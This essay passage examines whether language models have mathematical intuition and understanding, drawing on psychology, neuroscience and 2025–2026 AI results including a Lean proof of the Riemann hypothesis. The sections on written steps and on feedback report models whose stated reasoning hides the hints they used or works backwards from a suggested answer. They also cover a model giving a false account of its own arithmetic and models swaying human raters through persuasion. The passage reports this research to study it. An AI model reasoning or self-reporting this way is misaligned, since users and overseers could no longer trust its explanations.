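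The feedback is also based only on what the author wrote. Prediction should therefore produce good intuitions about what mathematicians write, and these will usually be good intuitions about mathematics too, because most published mathematics is correct. The two differ where many writers make the same mistake, and where mathematicians leave something out. Tao tells students that books show only the polished result, and that working through failed approaches is essential to understanding a subject. Papers include few of those failures, so a model trained on them gets little practice at judging which approaches won't work.

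Post-training on checked solutions exposes the model to failures, because it makes its own attempts and many go wrong. This meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better, but a single mark for a long solution is poor feedback. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, only about 36% of its attempts will contain no mistakes. A failed attempt will usually contain one or two bad steps, and the mark doesn't show which they are. Like Benny, the model can also earn full marks with bad reasoning. A program that checks every line of a formal proof avoids much of this problem.

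Human ratings can be worse feedback than a single mark, because the model can influence them. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with unwashed hands and was infecting them himself. A model that learns to write persuasively may likewise cause the approval that seems to confirm its answers.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can have skill in some of their tasks and none in others, without knowing which are which. The same is probably true of models. A program can check an answer in seconds, but mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new definition was worth making.

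### Fast answers and written steps

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, argues that language models have something like System 1. One sentence rarely captures an intuition, he says, but a vast number of sentences from different people may capture much of what they find obvious. People also develop intuition through repeated experience, absorbing patterns they can't state, and training gives a model a great deal of repetition. People voicing an intuition often choose their words as they go, without listing the alternatives, and a model produces text in much the same way.

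If this is right, the chain of thought may be the model's deliberation, though some models can also answer accurately without it. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) tested the comparison with questions like the bat-and-ball problem. As earlier models grew larger, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, as people do. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly and often wrote out their reasoning, which the researchers compared to a person using a notepad. But those models stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from writing out steps. Their fast answers may be good in the way a chess master's are, or the models may simply have seen many similar puzzles.

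Sun thinks the whole model, including its chain of thought, corresponds to intuition, and that full deliberation requires separate components that follow explicit rules. A chain of thought comes from the same next-token process as everything else a model writes, so one could call it a series of intuitions. But Thurston says that mathematicians don't generally rely on the formal rules of deduction while thinking either, which weakens this objection. Sun was also writing about models from before o1, and models trained to reason in writing have since become much better at long problems.

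A harder question is whether a model's written steps produce its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models on questions with added hints. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

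Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a suggested answer. They asked it for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model can't easily calculate such a cosine. Their trace showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4.

In other cases the steps matter. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short and made them answer at once. This changed fewer than one answer in ten on some sets of questions, but more than half on a set of algebra problems. The steps seem to matter most when a model can't reach the answer in one pass. They can carry intermediate results without fully describing how the model reached its answer. Published proofs also leave out part of how a result was found, and Poincaré's readers didn't need to know that a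 key idea came to him as he boarded a bus.

### A pattern in millions of knots

In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and several mathematicians published a paper in *Nature* on guiding human intuition with AI. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the phrase in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He says that a mathematical idea is intuitive if it makes sense to somebody without explicit calculation, often because it connects with a familiar sense of number, space or motion. Teachers try to provide such connections, but none would try to guide students' intuition by reporting a pattern that usually holds across millions of examples.

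One of the projects concerned knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. The mathematicians wanted to connect a number called the signature, which comes from algebra, with measurements from geometry. They trained a small network on 2.7 million knots to predict the signature from about a dozen of these measurements, and it was right 78% of the time. Further analysis showed that its predictions depended almost entirely on three of the measurements. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity they called the slope, and found that the signature was roughly half the slope.

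They then guessed a limit on how far the two could differ:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and the volume is another geometric measurement. They suspected that certain knots would break this rule, generated about 36,000 of them and found some that did. They changed the formula to take account of a further measurement and proved the new version. Davis points out that the network only showed which measurements mattered. People found the formula, doubted it, repaired it and proved it.

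By Simon's definition, the network had a sort of intuition about signatures, because it gave fairly good answers from cues. Davis uses "intuition" to mean a grasp of why something should be so. Mathematicians use the word in both ways. Poincaré's certainty on the bus was a judgment about what was true, whereas Thurston's microscope helps people see why something is true. A language model could be very good at judging what is true but poor at grasping why.

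Davis's argument concerns a network that received only lists of numbers, so it doesn't settle whether language models can have mathematical intuition. Language models are also trained on teachers' analogies, reasons and descriptions of diagrams. Davis also says that people often gain an intuitive grasp by working through many examples, so learning from examples can't by itself rule out intuition. His objection suggests asking what a system can do with a pattern it has found, such as predicting where the pattern will fail.

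### Mathematics outside the language areas

If people did mathematics with the same parts of the brain they use for language, it would be less surprising that a system trained on text could do it too. Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues (1999) tested this for arithmetic in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*. They taught people who spoke both Russian and English sums in one language, then tested them in both. People were slower in the language they hadn't been taught in when they had to give the exact answer, but not when they only had to pick the closest number. Brain scans showed more activity during exact addition in a region of the left frontal lobe that is also active when people associate words. During approximate addition, there was more activity in regions of both parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, which also handle space.

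Marie Amalric and Dehaene (2016) then studied advanced mathematics by scanning 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. The participants listened to statements and had about four seconds to judge whether each was true, false or meaningless. When the mathematicians considered statements from algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, the active brain regions were largely outside the language areas and overlapped with regions that respond to simple numbers in everyone.

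Zaker (2019), in *A memory theoretic approach for investigating the roles of language and intuition*, objects that mathematicians don't do research by quickly judging statements. Judging a statement in a few seconds draws mostly on what a person already knows, while finding a proof requires holding and changing information over a longer time. He cites experiments in which people found it harder to count or calculate while repeating irrelevant words, which suggests they normally use inner speech to keep track. The scans therefore don't show that mathematicians can do without language.

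Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men who had lost most of their grammar to brain damage. The men couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence that still made sense with the roles reversed, but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both. Adults can therefore do at least some exact arithmetic with little grammar, although these men had learned arithmetic when their language was intact.

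These results weaken the argument that language models understand mathematics because they, like people, think in words. A person can have fluent language without mathematical skill, or the reverse, so a model's fluency is weak evidence that it can do mathematics.

Brain scans show which tissue is active when someone thinks, not what information that person needed in order to learn, so they don't rule out learning mathematics from text. A network trained on text can also develop its own specialised parts, such as the neurons Llama-3.1-8B uses for both sums and months, and isn't a copy of the brain's language areas.

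Mathematical thought also doesn't seem to depend on sight. Amalric, Dehaene and a colleague later scanned three blind mathematicians and found activity in much the same regions as in sighted ones. But the blind mathematicians had learned about space by touching things and moving around, which a model trained only on text cannot do.

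## What the mathematics that models now produce shows about understanding

In 2026, language models began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. How strongly these results suggest understanding depends on how carefully people have checked them, where the ideas came from, and what people and other programs contributed.

### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It scored 35 points out of 42, which is gold-medal level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, used no tools and wrote its answers in ordinary language, and former medallists graded them. However, people who set Olympiad problems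 already know a fairly short solution to each one, and there is no guarantee of that for a research problem.

A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of them. GPT-5 had instead found solutions that were already published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

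The result that OpenAI announced in May 2026 was new. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. If 100 points form a 10 × 10 grid with neighbours one unit apart, there are 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid until a chess knight's move is one unit long raises the number to 288. For very large grids, the best choice of distance gives about

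n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant, so the exponent gets slowly closer to 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does better than this, apart from the value of c. An unreleased OpenAI model proved him wrong.

The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture a "spectacular solution" (The Washington Post, 2026). Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model produced the disproof, but people did most of the work around it. Erdős had posed a precise question, and outside mathematicians checked the answer, wrote it up for others to read and judged that it mattered.

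In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. Specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This makes the proofs weaker evidence of original thinking, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Fluids and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and checking it and translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof,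 took another 17.

According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, mathematicians still thought on 20 November that this proof appeared correct but needed more vetting. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a stronger result that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced the same day. The two had earlier accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the accusation were true, the September proof would be no less correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find ideas of its own.

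In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

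Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI slop".

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the model tried about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model at least partly succeeded on about 9% of them. That is remarkable for open problems, but people who read only the published manuscripts don't see the failures.

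### The Riemann hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked result is also the most famous. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be off by more than about 550 there, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

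On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Newspapers reported that a written version ran to 250,000 pages, but he later said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a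 false one. The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards the prize.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some easily located ones, lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps.

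The first step shows that a certain sum over primes stays below roughly √x throughout long stretches of numbers x. The second rules out zeros of zeta to the right of the line. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing by about x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰, ignoring constants, that is 10¹², a hundred times the limit of 10¹⁰. The third step rules out zeros to the left of the line, because by symmetry each would have a mirror image on the right.

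Mathematicians understand the last two steps well, but the first is difficult. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about a simpler system that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, or how many times over an expression is zero at one point. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2, and mathematicians can detect this with calculus because the expression's first two derivatives are also zero there. But nobody can differentiate whole numbers in the same way.

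Alpöge looked for a substitute. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he guided the work to the right setting. There he and Claude considered a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate some multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum over primes up to X needed a chain of about √X links, so about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him from about this point.

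Alpöge also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his warning that his own account of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Nobody outside the collaboration can say exactly how much Alpöge did, because the only description of the work is his own, with a timeline that Claude helped to write.

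### Whether people understand the proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in September 2026 that certifying a proof does not make it intelligible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon became an extreme example, because a reader could know with near certainty that every step was valid and still have no idea why the hypothesis was true.

Mathematicians have been trying to close this gap. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in two much shorter editions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide with help from three AI systems, and his web page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026), tracks the progress. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026) then gave a short derivation that builds on both.

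| Version | Date | Length | State of the main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Proved |
| Sernau's readable Lean edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Proved |
| Sernau's compact Lean edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Proved |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Reduced to thirteen hypotheses, none of them fully proved |
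| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | Short | Key arithmetic bound not derived |

The versions that a computer can check are complete, but these two written for people leave out the hardest step, where Claude also seems to have contributed most. There are much longer write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did a large share of the work on them and that no one has yet completed an independent review.

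Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. For people who share Thurston's view that mathematics is about human understanding, most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis may still need to be done.

Conrad's complaint is about people, though, and doesn't settle whether Claude understands the proof. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. No person could take in all the cases at once, yet hardly anyone concluded that the computer understood maps. People may find a proof unintelligible because a machine has grasped something they haven't, or because the proof contains little to grasp beyond a huge number of steps.

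### Whether the model understands it

If Alpöge's account is right, Claude chose to give the chain √X links without being told to, unlike the four-colour program, which followed instructions that people had written. Working out that length requires seeing how it affects the final estimate, and grasping such dependencies is part of what understanding means here. Claude could have guessed the length by luck, but Alpöge says that there were tens of such moments.

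The shorter editions also suggest some understanding. Sernau and his colleagues, working with Claude, cut the original by 99.6% in five days. They did this by rewriting it, and someone who rewrites an argument that thoroughly usually has to know what each part is for. Deleting lines at random and recompiling would eventually remove some of the clutter without that knowledge, because Lean checks whether a proof still works. It isn't clear how much of the knowledge used in the rewriting came from Claude and how much from Sernau's team.

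Other evidence counts against understanding. If a mathematician had found this proof but could produce only a confusing summary of it, colleagues would doubt that she understood it. That inference is less reliable for a language model. Claude, for example, gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. Claude also judged its own prospects poorly. Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a 0.05% chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days.

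Mathematicians have a good way to test whether somebody understands a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that resembles the zeta function and has the same kind of symmetry, but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof must therefore fail when applied to their function, and someone who understands the proof can point to the step that fails. One could ask Claude to identify that step, and then to predict what would go wrong with a chain half as long. Good answers would show the connected abilities that Queloz and Beckmann's calculator lacks. To show that Claude met their full definition, researchers would also have to trace what happened inside the model.

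Extending the method would also be evidence of understanding. At the end of November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had adapted the argument to a wider family of functions. Root.cz notes that Axiom's version assumes three outside results, and people still have to compare the Lean statements of those results with the originals. If the extension holds up, the proof's method is somewhat general, but that would be evidence of Claude's understanding only to the extent that Claude found the extension.

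### What mathematicians said models lacked

In 2025, Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini had written on 29 very hard problems. They found that the model had enormous knowledge but tended to guess from patterns, skipped proofs and showed little creativity. The complaint about skipped proofs no longer applies to systems that produce complete Lean proofs, but these systems might still guess an idea first and prove it afterwards, much as Poincaré did.

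Terence Tao said in a 2025 podcast that mathematicians have a sense of smell for whether an approach will work, and that it wasn't clear how to give one to AI. Claude's choice of √X looks like only a partial counterexample, because a good sense of smell should also keep a mathematician away from bad approaches, and a finished proof doesn't show which of those were tried. Records of failed attempts would be the right data for testing Tao's claim. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, and Epoch AI has started a test on open Erdős problems that also counts failures.

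In December 2025, Tao wrote that current tools were approaching "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence. He used "cleverness" to mean solving many kinds of hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means. The first Lean proof fits this description fairly well, since Alpöge himself said it was full of garbage, but the compact version fits it less well.

Tao also said in March 2026 that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to make a new connection. Root.cz describes a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, which belong to a different part of number theory.

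Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist like Tao, said in February 2026 that he hadn't seen a convincing example of a language model producing a genuinely new concept. This doubt has held up better than most. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method were already in the literature, and a chain of √X lifts is a new use of old concepts, as far as anyone can tell from the current explanations. The chain could become a concept in its own right if mathematicians find it useful elsewhere, but that may take years.

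The October manuscripts may come closer to what Hairer wanted. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked.

### Which sceptical claims the results affect

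The results count against the view of the careful sceptic from the first section, who thinks that models blend memorised examples and so do badly on cases far from their training data. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had been naming the problem as a test of advanced AI for decades, so it was not picked afterwards because a model happened to solve it. Only a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

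The sceptic can answer that Claude blended pieces of existing mathematics. That is probably true in some sense, but it is also true of many human proofs. To keep the claim testable, the sceptic would have to name in advance something that blending can't do. Inventing a fruitful concept, as Hairer suggested, is a reasonable candidate.

Lean removes Shanahan's worry about invalid steps in this proof. It also lets a model check its answers, much as a map lets Bob check his. By Shanahan's standard, a system that uses a proof checker therefore has a better claim to mathematical beliefs than a bare model does, but no better claim to beliefs about countries.

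Other sceptical arguments did not imply that models would fail at mathematics. Searle would object just as much to a machine that could prove every theorem, and so would Floridi and colleagues, who require conscious agency. Harnad's question about "horse" also remains unanswered, because the proof concerns numbers.

### How much of the credit belongs to prediction

None of these results came from a model that had only learned to predict text. OpenAI attributes its 2025 Olympiad score to general-purpose reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to success, and to giving the model more time to compute. Its Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. But the company says nearly every manuscript in the October release came from one agent answering one prompt. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just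 posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results.

Search combined with a checker can make a weak guesser look strong. If a model has one chance in a thousand of proposing the right argument for a small result, 3,000 independent attempts will include that argument about 95% of the time. The checker will then pick it out, so most of the success comes from repetition.

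For a longer proof, with a thousand options at each of 100 steps, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Lean can rule out invalid steps, but most valid steps lead nowhere, and Lean doesn't show which ones are useful. Finding the proof therefore requires proposing good steps far more often than chance would. In these systems the language model mostly does this, along with Alpöge in the Riemann case.

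The model's proposals look like the best candidate for a machine counterpart of mathematical intuition, and it learned to make them through at least two kinds of training. Learning to predict text exposed it to Stepanov's method, theta lifts and the rest of the literature. Training on checked solutions then reinforced the approaches that lead to correct answers. If the result of the base-model experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe also holds for the systems that produce research mathematics, prediction supplied much of the ability and later training taught the model when to use it. Nobody has published such an experiment for a model of this size.
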